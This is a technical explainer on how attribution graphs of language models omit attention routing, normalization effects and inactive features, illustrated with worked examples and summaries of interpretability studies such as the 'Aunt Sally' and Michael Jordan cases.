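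Golden's matrices are distinctive because they come from the model's own weights and their contents look meaningful. For the Marin prompt, the dominant input directions corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the dominant output directions to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". Golden also took a matrix computed at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the processing of other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, so the matrix evidently conveyed the concept even on an input for which it was not exact. Golden shows only three such examples and describes them as pilot results.

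Golden states that the reconstruction holds only at the input itself. A short distance away, the detached Jacobian "will be extremely different because the manifold is highly curved". The first version of the paper nevertheless called the models "locally linear", but the final version uses the more accurate term "pointwise" linear. Golden's matrices have to be recomputed for every input, unlike the matrix of a piecewise linear network, which stays the same throughout a region.

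### In what sense the frozen model resembles a Taylor approximation

Ameisen and colleagues call their local replacement model similar in spirit to a Taylor approximation, in that it agrees with the original model near the operating point and diverges further away. This seems to contradict the account above, but both descriptions are right because they refer to different kinds of agreement.

The Taylor comparison holds for the output's value. The frozen model and the original give the same output on the prompt, and both outputs change gradually as long as no feature crosses its threshold, so they stay arbitrarily close for a small enough change in the input. In the two-key example, they differ by only 0.01 at $a = 1.01$. In this respect the frozen model is like a zeroth-order Taylor approximation, which matches a function's value but not necessarily its slope. A first-order approximation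 would also have to predict the change in the output, and in the same example the frozen map misses two thirds of that change. Golden's warning is about first-order agreement and about exact equality, which generally fails as soon as the input changes.

The two frozen models also differ in how much they hold constant. Golden freezes the nonlinear factors inside the MLPs. In the local replacement model, transcoder features can still vary, so an upstream change can strengthen a feature, switch it off or activate a new one. If a change doesn't affect the attention patterns or normalization denominators, the replacement model can have the correct slope as well as the correct value, provided the transcoders respond as the MLPs do. The error terms limit this further because they hold constant the part of each MLP's output that the transcoders fail to capture, even when the MLP's input changes.

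Golden suggests that behavior near an input may matter less for language models than for other functions, because real inputs are sequences of tokens and the points between token embeddings don't correspond to any text. That argument applies to methods that explain outputs from inputs, but researchers test an attribution graph by setting features to zero, reversing them or amplifying them, which moves the residual stream to points that the prompt alone never produced.

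## What fixed attention patterns leave out

Attribution graphs treat attention weights as constants, so they show what information moved between positions but not why the attention heads attended where they did. They also don't show which heads moved the information, because each edge is a sum over all the heads and chains of heads that connect its two features. If one head contributes 3 to an edge and another contributes −2.5, the edge weight is 0.5, and a reader can't distinguish it from an edge where a single head contributes 0.5.

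*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) identifies both omissions and proposes a way to address them. The gap remains in standard attribution graphs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, says that a local replacement model's explanation does not cover attention routing.

### A feature that acts only on the score

In the earlier example with two keys, the feature affected both the attention score and the copied value, so the frozen map captured part of its effect. Suppose instead that a feature $b$ affects only the score. Key 1 has score $4b$ and value 1, and key 2 has score 2 and value −1. The gap between the scores is $4b - 2$, and the weight on key 1 and the output are

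$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(4b-2)}}, \qquad y = p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-1) = 2p - 1.$$

When $b = 1$, the attention weight on key 1 is 0.881 and the output is 0.762. In the frozen map, the two values contribute 0.881 and −0.119, which sum to the output. The edge from feature $b$ to the output has zero weight because $b$ appears in neither value. Yet removing $b$ changes the score gap from 2 to −2, which lowers the attention weight on key 1 to 0.119 and flips the sign of the output, to −0.762.

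The graph doesn't show that anything is missing. The contributions add up to the correct total, and there is no error node because no transcoder failed. The completeness score doesn't fall either, because only error nodes and pruned nodes that had some influence lower it. If $b$ has no other route to the output, pruning removes it from the graph.

The true Jacobian does have a nonzero entry for $b$. The slope at $b = 1$ is 0.84, so the tangent predicts that removing the feature lowers the output to −0.078, a little over half of the real drop. But the tangent fails when the head already puts nearly all its weight on one key. If the gap were $20b - 10$, the output at $b = 1$ would be almost exactly 1 and the slope only 0.002. The tangent would predict almost no change, while removing $b$ would take the output to almost −1. The effect of $b$ is easy to see only in the score, before the softmax.

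### "Aunt Sally" and the multiple-choice question

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which fixed attention patterns make their graphs "essentially useless". For their case studies, they concentrated on prompts where the computation did not depend mainly on the choice of position, so the published graphs are a favorable sample in this respect.

In one prompt, a narrator recalls how much they loved "visiting Aunt Sally", and the next sentence breaks off after "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". The attribution graph has direct edges from features for the token "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the "Sally" logit. These edges show only that "Sally" occurred earlier, which is also true of "visiting" and "sad". The graph leaves out a mechanism called induction, in which one head records at "Sally" that the preceding word was "Aunt",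 and a later head, at the second "Aunt", attends to the token that followed the first "Aunt". Researchers had already found this mechanism in two-layer models by studying QK circuits, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might count as a step backward in this case.

The other failure involves a question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". In the graph, the answer comes from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", from the token "B" and from features for saying "B". The graph does not show how the model picked out 1945. The researchers investigated manually and found three features that fire on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They could only guess how the features lead to the answer. The final position may attend to the option marked as correct and copy its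 letter from there, or the model may attach a shared label to "B" and "1945" and use it to attend directly to the letter.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues start from the fact that an attention score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the residual stream at the query position and linear in the residual stream at the key position. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer. It writes the vector at each position as a sum of feature vectors $d_i$ with activations $z_i$, a bias and a reconstruction error. Substituting these sums into the score and multiplying out gives

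$$x_q^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} z_i^{(q)} z_j^{(k)} \; d_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, d_j \;+\; \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

Each term pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature, and the terms sum to the attention score. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. Ge and colleagues had already split scores this way in GPT-2 small. If the model normalizes the residual stream first, the feature vectors must pass through a linearized version of that step. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, and the expansion must then adjust for this rotation.

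Each entry in such a table is the product of the query feature's activation, the key feature's activation and the connection between the two features.

| | Key feature 1 (activation 1) | Key feature 2 (activation 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature 1 (activation 2) | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 | 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Query feature 2 (activation 1) | 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5 |

The score is 2. Removing query feature 1 lowers it by 3, the sum of the first row, and removing key feature 1 lowers it by 3.5, the sum of the first column. Removing both lowers it by 3.5 rather than 6.5, because the entry of 3 depends on both features and is included in both sums. Each contribution to the score therefore belongs to a pair of features, and the algebra doesn't determine how to divide it between them.

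In the example with $b$, the expansion has an entry of 4 for $b$ at key 1, paired with a constant on the query side, so it shows $b$ even though $b$ has no edge in the graph.

The drawback is the number of terms. With about a hundred active features at each position, every head has about 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. Ameisen and colleagues expected this quadratic growth to be a problem. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest, an approach they describe as "somewhat brute force".

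### Tracing an edge to its heads

A QK attribution is useful only for a head that matters to the output, so researchers also need to know which heads carry a given edge. This is hard to compute in a transcoder graph because the number of possible paths between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Cross-layer transcoders do not help, because their features can also be many layers apart.

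Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing features at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer and no chain of heads fits inside it. They call this checkpointing. An edge between features in adjacent layers has three parts: one through attention, one through the MLP and one along the residual connection. For a source $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target $t$ at position $p_t$, the attention part is

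$$\sum_{h} z_s z_t \; A^{h}_{p_t p_s}\; d_t^{T} W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, d_s .$$

Each term of the sum is the head loading of one head $h$. The formula uses the target's decoder vector and activation where the edge weight of a transcoder graph uses the target's encoder vector. Kamath and colleagues regard an autoencoder's encoder only as a tool for finding activations.

Kamath and colleagues considered two other sets of checkpoints: autoencoders trained on the output of each attention layer, and multi-token transcoders, which imitate an attention layer with features that travel along mixtures of its attention patterns. Both let reconstruction errors build up in the residual stream from layer to layer, until error nodes dominated the attributions. The residual-stream autoencoders avoid this and make attention easier to explain, but no transcoder replaces the MLPs, so the path through them is no longer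 linear, which is the difficulty transcoders were meant to remove. The MLP part of an edge is instead a gradient through the original neurons, and they warn that it may be uninterpretable or hold only very close to the prompt.

### What interventions confirmed

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the prediction. Their QK attributions suggest that they follow two overlapping rules, attending to any name and attending especially to the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from only those heads' QK circuits. The heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This intervention is the real-model counterpart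 of removing $b$, since it has a large effect that comes entirely from changing the attention scores.

The label on "Sally" comes from an earlier step, in which heads at "Sally" attend to the preceding "Aunt" because query-side features for first names interact with key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". Kamath and colleagues left out the role of position, which must matter when a text mentions several people with titles.

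They had to steer (deliberately alter) surprisingly many heads. They suspect that other heads compensate, so that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not steering, steering fewer than half as many heads had the same effect, which supports this explanation. Freezing attention patterns prevents this compensation, so an experiment that does so can overstate how much a few heads matter.

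A single pair of features is rarely the whole explanation, as a variant of the prompt with an "Aunt Mary Sue" shows. After the second "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" interact with features for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The cross terms between these two pairs are weak, so the head makes at least two independent comparisons and adds the results.

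Given the French for 'The opposite of "small" is', Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand". The original graph has edges from features for smallness to features for largeness but does not show what reverses the meaning. The new attributions trace these edges to a limited set of attention heads. When the researchers suppressed features for "opposite" on the query side, the model offered French synonyms of "small", such as "faible". Suppressing adjective features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

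For the World War II question, the attention heads that lead the model to answer "B" respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of this interaction is with the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Another part arises only when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B, injected them into A or C, and report that the results support this mechanism. These features appear to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but the explanation is incomplete because error nodes obscure the features' inputs from other positions.

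In one example, the model was asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When the prompt said red instead, it answered "No". The researchers expected the model to recall a banana's color and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. In the yellow prompt, a feature for plausible properties leads to "Yes", and in the red prompt, a feature for discordant statements leads to "No". Both receive their input mainly from features at the word "banana", many of them generic noun features, and the differences between these inputs do not explain the opposite answers.

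The explanation is that different heads carry the edges depending on whether the color fits the object. Kamath and colleagues call the two groups concordance heads and discordance heads. The combination of "banana" and "yellow" raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while "banana" and "red" do the reverse. Whichever group attends to "banana" then outputs its own signal, match or mismatch. A graph that adds up all heads and treats their attention as given doesn't show which group carried an edge or why that group attended to "banana".

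To test it, the researchers strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in these heads' queries on the yellow prompt. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No" at moderate steering strengths. Scaling the output of even one such head could reverse the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads, perhaps because a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct but can fail on one.

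The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The relevant query-side feature responds to numbers spaced five apart. The researchers again saw no clear sign that the model first computes the sum. They call their conclusion preliminary and do not yet know how many kinds of properties these heads can check.

### Competition between positions

QK attributions explain a score, but the head's output depends on attention weights, and each weight depends on the scores at all positions. Suppose a head gives token A a score of 5 and token B a score of 3, and there are no other tokens. B receives a weight of 0.12. Without A, B receives a weight of 1, although its score and the feature pairs that produce it have not changed. The head follows the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B", but the attributions for B do not contain that rule. A feature pair that raises every score by the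 same amount can also appear as a large term and have no effect, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They can compute attributions, including negative ones, at every position, but a person has to look through them to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere. The problem remained in May 2026. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe an interactive tool for studying heads and write that they would miss any logic based on competition between keys, because they had examined only one pair of positions at a time.

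The attributions also describe only one prompt, so a rule inferred from them can be wrong for other prompts. Luger and colleagues studied an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps to process years, which the tokenizer splits into a "1" and three more digits. On individual examples, the attributions paired a feature for the "1" with a feature for the remaining digits, as expected if the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers put each year into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a cutoff that neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed.

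### Studying heads across many texts

*HeadVis* addresses the dependence on one prompt by showing how a head behaves over a large body of text. It shows that the head that handles years also links the parts of long words that the tokenizer splits, as well as successive line breaks. An analysis of one narrow task would have revealed only one of these three behaviors.

By contrast, the head behind the multiple-choice answers was most active on examples that were not multiple-choice questions. In sentiment classification and dialogue, as in multiple-choice questions, it attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it. Luger and colleagues think this is one general behavior, but they have checked only a handful of examples and cannot yet describe it precisely enough to test.

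Much of a computation can lie in determining which position a head attends to. In a rhyming poem, a head at the end of "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream". The QK circuit matches the vowel sound of the current line ending with that of the earlier one, and the OV circuit copies the line break as it would in word-for-word induction. A graph with fixed attention would include the copying but omit the rhyme.

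Another head attends to items that do not fit. In 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", where one city was foreign, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others 98 percent of the time. The head's weights produce this preference. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key projections, the average similarity is −0.47 for a country and its own cities, and close to zero for a country and foreign cities.

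On ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an "a" that seemed unrelated from the words alone. An earlier head had copied features for Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian organization. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Much of this head's behavior still does not clearly fit the pattern.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also works across many prompts but has a narrower target. The researchers first choose a property, such as belonging to the category that the prompt asks about. They average the products of query and key vectors over cases where the property matches, then subtract the average over cases where it does not. The difference isolates the directions in which a head compares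 that property, without any trained autoencoder.

In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, each of five categories, including fruits and animals, needed only one direction. In prompts that assign objects to boxes, the order in which an object appeared took up two or three dimensions, and the object's identity nine or ten. Swapping the category directions between two tokens shifted only part of the attention from one to the other, so the head uses information that the method did not capture. Swapping order and identity together shifted most of the attention. When Lee and colleagues split the scores in one example between these two properties, part remained unexplained. The method also requires researchers to know beforehand what to look for, whereas QK attributions can reveal an unexpected pair of features.

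### When a head is the wrong unit

These analyses all explain heads one at a time, which may be misleading if the model has attention superposition, meaning that it spreads a single behavior over several heads and each head takes part in several behaviors. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested for this with multi-token transcoders on an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They consider this moderate evidence for attention superposition. As of 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

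Multi-token transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, so they cannot explain those patterns. Jermyn and colleagues therefore also tried to learn matched pairs of query and key features. Each feature would interact only with its partner, so the number of interacting pairs would not grow quadratically with the number of features. With one-dimensional features, the researchers could not reproduce the attention patterns well while keeping few features active. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features they added.

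Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces the whole attention layer. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) train thousands of small heads to reproduce the layer's output. Each small head writes in one direction, and only the most active heads contribute to the output at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 small heads replace the 32 original heads of a layer, with 128 active at each token. In the smaller Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the original 12, with 64 active.

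About a quarter of the small learned heads drew on several original heads, which fits the idea of superposition. In automated interpretability tests on Pythia-160M, the small heads scored better than autoencoder features in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3 and about the same in 15. For "36+62=", the Llama model used three small heads to fetch each number. For 36, one head responded to first numbers from 27 to 43 and the other two responded to overlapping ranges of the last digit, which together single out 36.

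Lorsa simplifies the copying far more than the choice of position. Accuracy dropped when He and colleagues reduced the dimension of the QK circuits, so they kept the original dimension and let groups of small heads share a circuit. The 32,000 Lorsa heads for a Llama layer share 256 QK circuits. Most of these heads are never active, and together they still fail to reproduce part of the layer's output.

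Lorsa has since become part of attribution graphs. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the public website Neuronpedia could generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, using models from the OpenMOSS group at Fudan University. Lorsa's small heads appear as nodes beside the transcoder features, and each is listed with the query and key features that contribute most to its attention.

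### Training a model to attend less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model instead of the method of analysis. They add an on-off gate to every connection between two positions in every head, then continue training to close as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss near its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its connections, with a loss target of 3.50 against an original loss of 3.48. OLMo-7B kept 0.44 percent, with a target of 2.29 against an original 2.25.

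To find the heads behind an edge, Draye and colleagues calculate its weight twice, once as usual and once with a chosen head blocked. The difference is the total of all paths through that head, so they don't have to list them individually. But the scores of different heads overlap. In the earlier toy model with four paths and a frozen map of 3.3, the first-layer head accounts for 2.8 and the second-layer head for 2.1. These add up to 4.9, more than the full 3.3, because two of the paths pass through both heads and are counted twice.

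Across ten pruned graphs for GPT-2, the sparse model used 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs (connections between two positions in one head) and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90 percent of an average edge. The calculation for one graph took minutes instead of hours, because closed connections contribute exactly zero and can be skipped. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80 percent of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. Features for both "opposite" and "large" shaped the keys of those five heads, much as Kamath and colleagues found for antonyms in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

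These explanations apply to the retrained model. Its similar loss shows that it predicts text about as well as the original, but the original may reach the same predictions by a different mechanism. The original's more diffuse attention suggests that it often does. Draye and colleagues could make feature graphs only for GPT-2, since training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo-7B was too expensive. Their gates act after the softmax, so a position behind a closed gate sends no information, but its score still reduces the weights of the open positions. The retrained model therefore still has the competition between positions that QK attributions do not explain.

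## What fixed normalization and a fixed set of active features leave out

When one component of a residual stream grows, normalization scales down the others, much as softmax lowers the attention to other positions when one position's score rises. An attribution graph omits this effect because it holds the normalization denominators fixed. It also shows only the features that were active on the prompt, so it omits any feature whose inactivity affected the answer.

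### What a constant denominator changes

The simplest normalization divides a vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the result is (0.6, 0.8). If the first entry doubles to 6, the length rises to about 7.21 and the result becomes (0.832, 0.555). The second entry of the result falls even though only the first entry of the input changed. A frozen version still divides by 5, so it leaves the second entry at 0.8.

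| Change to (3, 4) | True result | Frozen denominator | Tangent (true Jacobian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the first entry | (0.832, 0.555) | (1.2, 0.8) | (0.984, 0.512) |
| Remove the first entry | (0, 1) | (0, 0.8) | (0.216, 1.088) |
| Double both entries | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

In each row, the frozen result points in the same direction as the true one but has the wrong length. This always happens with a single normalization, because the true and frozen versions divide the same vector by different numbers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixed denominators cause some of the size errors they found when testing their graphs. Over several layers, the direction can also become wrong, because each layer adds its wrongly scaled output to a residual stream that has not been rescaled.

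The true Jacobian of this operation at (3, 4) is

$$J = \frac{1}{|x|}\left(I - \frac{x\,x^{T}}{|x|^{2}}\right) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.128 & -0.096 \\ -0.096 & 0.072 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying it by (3, 4) gives (0, 0). This is because stretching the whole vector leaves the normalized result unchanged (last row of the table), so the rate of change in the vector's own direction is zero.

This is a problem for any method that assigns credit by multiplying derivatives by inputs. The first entry would receive (0.384, −0.288) and the second (−0.384, 0.288), so the credits would sum to zero instead of the output, (0.6, 0.8). With a frozen denominator, the credits are (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8), which add up to the output.

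Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how much credit survives in layer normalization. If $R$ stands for an entry's value multiplied by the derivative of the model's output with respect to it, then

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_j R(y_j),$$

where $x$ is the input to the normalization, $y$ is its output and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the total gets through. A language model normalizes the residual stream one last time before it computes the logits, so the credits of all its components for any logit would sum to almost nothing. Ali and colleagues restored the total by treating the denominator as a constant, and they did the same with attention weights. The resulting explanations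 beat the existing methods in most of their tests.

But correct totals don't guarantee good explanations. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) proved a similar collapse and applied constant denominators to image classifiers, and also changed how they handled attention and activation functions. They scored each method by deleting the parts of an image it ranked most important first and measuring how much the classifier's performance dropped. Averaged over four image datasets, one gradient method improved from 48.1 to 62.8, but the plain product of gradient and input rose only from 37.0 to 38.1. These tests changed several components at once, so they don't show how much the denominators contributed.

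Freezing normalization removes the negative entries from the Jacobian. If the first entry of (3, 4) rises slightly, the first output rises at a rate of 0.128 and the second falls at a rate of 0.096. With normalization frozen, the rates are 0.2 and 0, which overstates the first effect by more than half and omits the second. If a feature weakens others by lengthening the residual stream vector, the graph therefore has no negative edges for that effect.

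### Self-repair through normalization

When experimenters remove a component from a model, the output often changes less than the component's contribution would suggest. Researchers call this self-repair, and the compensation between attention heads in the "Aunt Sally" experiments is one form of it. Normalization can cause self-repair even when no later component responds to the removal. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length gives a second entry of 0.8. Setting the first entry to zero before dividing raises the second to 1, because the vector is shorter.

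Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the size of this effect for an attention head that has only the final normalization after it. Let $S$ be the normalization factor before the removal and $S'$ the factor afterward. The head's direct effect, $DE$, is what its output adds to the logit of the correct token when the factor stays at $S$. The logit then changes by

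$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the factor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2 percent rescaling offsets more than a third of the loss because it applies to the whole logit.

The factor usually shrinks, since a head with a strong effect tends to write in a direction that other components also write in. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The factor fell on 91 percent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99 percent when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. Setting another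 last-layer head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been supporting it.

They estimate that normalization makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They used only the tokens on which each head had its largest direct effects, and limited each token's share to between 0 and 100 percent. Elsewhere they give the same figure as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. They present the figure as evidence that the effect exists and is not negligible, rather than as a precise measurement.

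Two studies from 2026 find a smaller role for normalization. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-known case in GPT-2 small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads raise their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues measured how much more damage removing a head does once the three main heads are gone. When they repeated the test with the normalization denominators frozen at their original values, the backup heads kept about 80 percent of this increase, while the average increase for the remaining heads dropped below zero. Rescaling had made many uninvolved heads look more important than they were, but it had not created the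 backups.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. When they altered these neurons, renormalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 30 percent, which concerns whole attention heads on ordinary text. Altering one or two neurons probably changes the length of the residual stream less than replacing a head's entire output does.

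Ahmad and colleagues attribute most of the compensation to counterweights, which are units that already oppose the verdict in the intact model. They describe a unit's contribution by

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the main neurons carry no information about the verdict, and −1 when their signal is reversed. A unit with an own contribution of 0.5 and a $\gamma$ of −1.5 contributes −1 in the intact model and 0.5 once the signal is gone. It appears to step in, but it has followed the same rule throughout. Of 81 units they tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. They had selected units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold for other units. The response also levels off for changes beyond a full reversal.

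An attribution graph can represent a counterweight, but it has no edge for repair through the denominator. The counterweight is active on the prompt, so the graph can include an edge into it from the main signal and a negative edge from it to the answer. Weakening the main signal then weakens the counterweight's opposition to the answer, as the graph would predict.

Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing normalization during ablations, since a changed denominator can push the model into states that no text would produce. Freezing it makes the experiment a cleaner test of the other components. But if the graph being tested already assumes fixed denominators, the experiment can't reveal errors caused by that assumption.

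### Why the residual stream grows with depth

In many models the norm of the residual stream grows at a roughly constant rate per layer. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports average growth per layer of 11 percent in GPT-2 small, 8 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 33 percent in Qwen3-8B-Base. A contribution that no later layer reinforces therefore shrinks relative to the stream. At 11 percent growth per layer, it has about 35 percent of its original relative size after ten layers.

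Attention and MLP layers receive only the normalized vector, so they have no direct information about this growth. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls this layernorm blindness. It makes precise deletion difficult, because a layer would have to write the exact negative of an old contribution to cancel it, and the right size depends on the vector's length before normalization, which the layer doesn't receive. Ameisen and colleagues repeat a conjecture that models instead write new information at a larger scale, so that it outweighs the old. Models would then have to amplify any information they keep repeatedly, which would help explain the chains of near-duplicate features in graphs built from per-layer transcoders.

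Drowning out is unlikely to be the only method, since *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* also finds that layers partly reverse what earlier ones wrote. *LayerRoPE* (2026) offers another interpretation of the growth. It finds that the learned constants in the normalization steps of 16 language models change with depth along a shared path, and it reads this as a code for a layer's position in the network. The growth may also simply be a drawback. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that the growth makes it harder for late layers to change the residual stream, and reports lengths up to 120 times greater in standard models than in models designed to avoid the problem.

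Frozen normalization denominators already account for the residual stream's growth on the prompt, so the edge from an early feature to a late one has the right size. But the graph doesn't show what caused that growth. Suppose an early feature writes (0, 4) to the residual stream and later layers add (10, 0). After normalization to unit length, the early feature's entry is 0.37 instead of 1. The later layers have reduced its influence by almost two thirds, but no edge in the graph represents this effect.

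### Features just below the threshold

The second restriction is that the graph includes only active features. With a JumpReLU, a feature's activation is zero until its preactivation passes a learned threshold, then jumps to the preactivation's value. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1, a preactivation of 0.98 and a virtual weight of 2 to some logit. The graph leaves it out because its activation, and therefore all its outgoing edges, would be zero. If the preactivation rises by 0.04, the feature activates at 1.02 and adds 2.04 to the logit. An ordinary ReLU feature with the same virtual weight would add only 0.04 if its preactivation rose from −0.02 to 0.02.

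The jump can't be predicted from the derivative, because the JumpReLU's slope is zero at 0.98, just as it is far below the threshold. The original MLP may not jump at all, since the threshold is part of the transcoder and the model's own neurons can respond gradually. If the MLP was already writing something in the feature's direction, the error node contains it.

The fixed denominators can keep such a feature inactive when it should activate. If an ablation shortens the residual stream from 5 to 4, as in the example above, normalization makes every remaining component 1.25 times as large as before. A preactivation of 0.98 that comes entirely from those components rises to 1.225, and the feature switches on. With the old denominator, the preactivation stays at 0.98 and the feature stays off.

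In the local replacement model, an upstream change can activate features that were inactive on the prompt. The graph lists only the features that were active, so a reader cannot tell which others were close to activating.

### When the explanation is a silent feature

A feature can be far below its threshold and still be essential to an explanation. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "Basketball". When they asked about "Michael Batkin", a name the model did not recognize, it apologized and said it could find no record of such a person.

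A group of "can't answer" features accounts for the difference. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group by default, and features for unfamiliar names add to its activation. Ameisen and colleagues report that features for known entities, or for questions with known answers, suppress it. The model therefore declines to answer unless such features suppress the group.

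Suppose, for illustration, that a "can't answer" feature has a default input of 3 and a threshold of 1. On the Batkin prompt, the feature fires at 3. On the Jordan prompt, known-entity features contribute −4, which lowers the preactivation to −1, so the feature is inactive. A standard graph of the Jordan answer contains neither the feature nor the edge of −4. It can show how "Jordan" leads to "Basketball", but not why the model answered instead of declining. Nothing in the graph indicates that anything is missing, which is also the case for a feature that acts only on attention scores.

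Interventions supported this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. However, activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt did not make it decline, and the successful experiments needed strengths well above the features' normal activations, so the circuit is probably incomplete.

The same mechanism can explain a false answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, perhaps because the name was familiar, even though the model lacked the answer. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. An explanation of the error must include why the "can't answer" features did not prevent it.

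Graphs do show suppression when the suppressed feature is one of their nodes. Mazur and colleagues found suppressor features in their graphs of an image generator, with negative edges that suppress a competing concept. Switching the image from one concept to another requires changing both the features for the concept that is present and those that suppress the alternative. A feature pushed below its threshold is not a node, so the graph has no edges to it from its suppressors.

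Studying connections across many prompts can still miss the strongest inhibitory ones. Researchers can try to separate real connections from accidental ones by looking for pairs of features that fire together. But a feature that reliably silences another never fires with it, so this filter would discard the connection between them.

### Finding the inactive features that matter

Ameisen and colleagues suggest three ways to address this and have used two of them. The first is to compare a pair of prompts, such as the Jordan and Batkin questions, and examine every feature that is active on at least one of them. This requires a second run and, more importantly, a well-chosen second prompt. The comparison reveals only features that this contrast turns on, and some of them may reflect incidental differences, such as the tokens in the two surnames.

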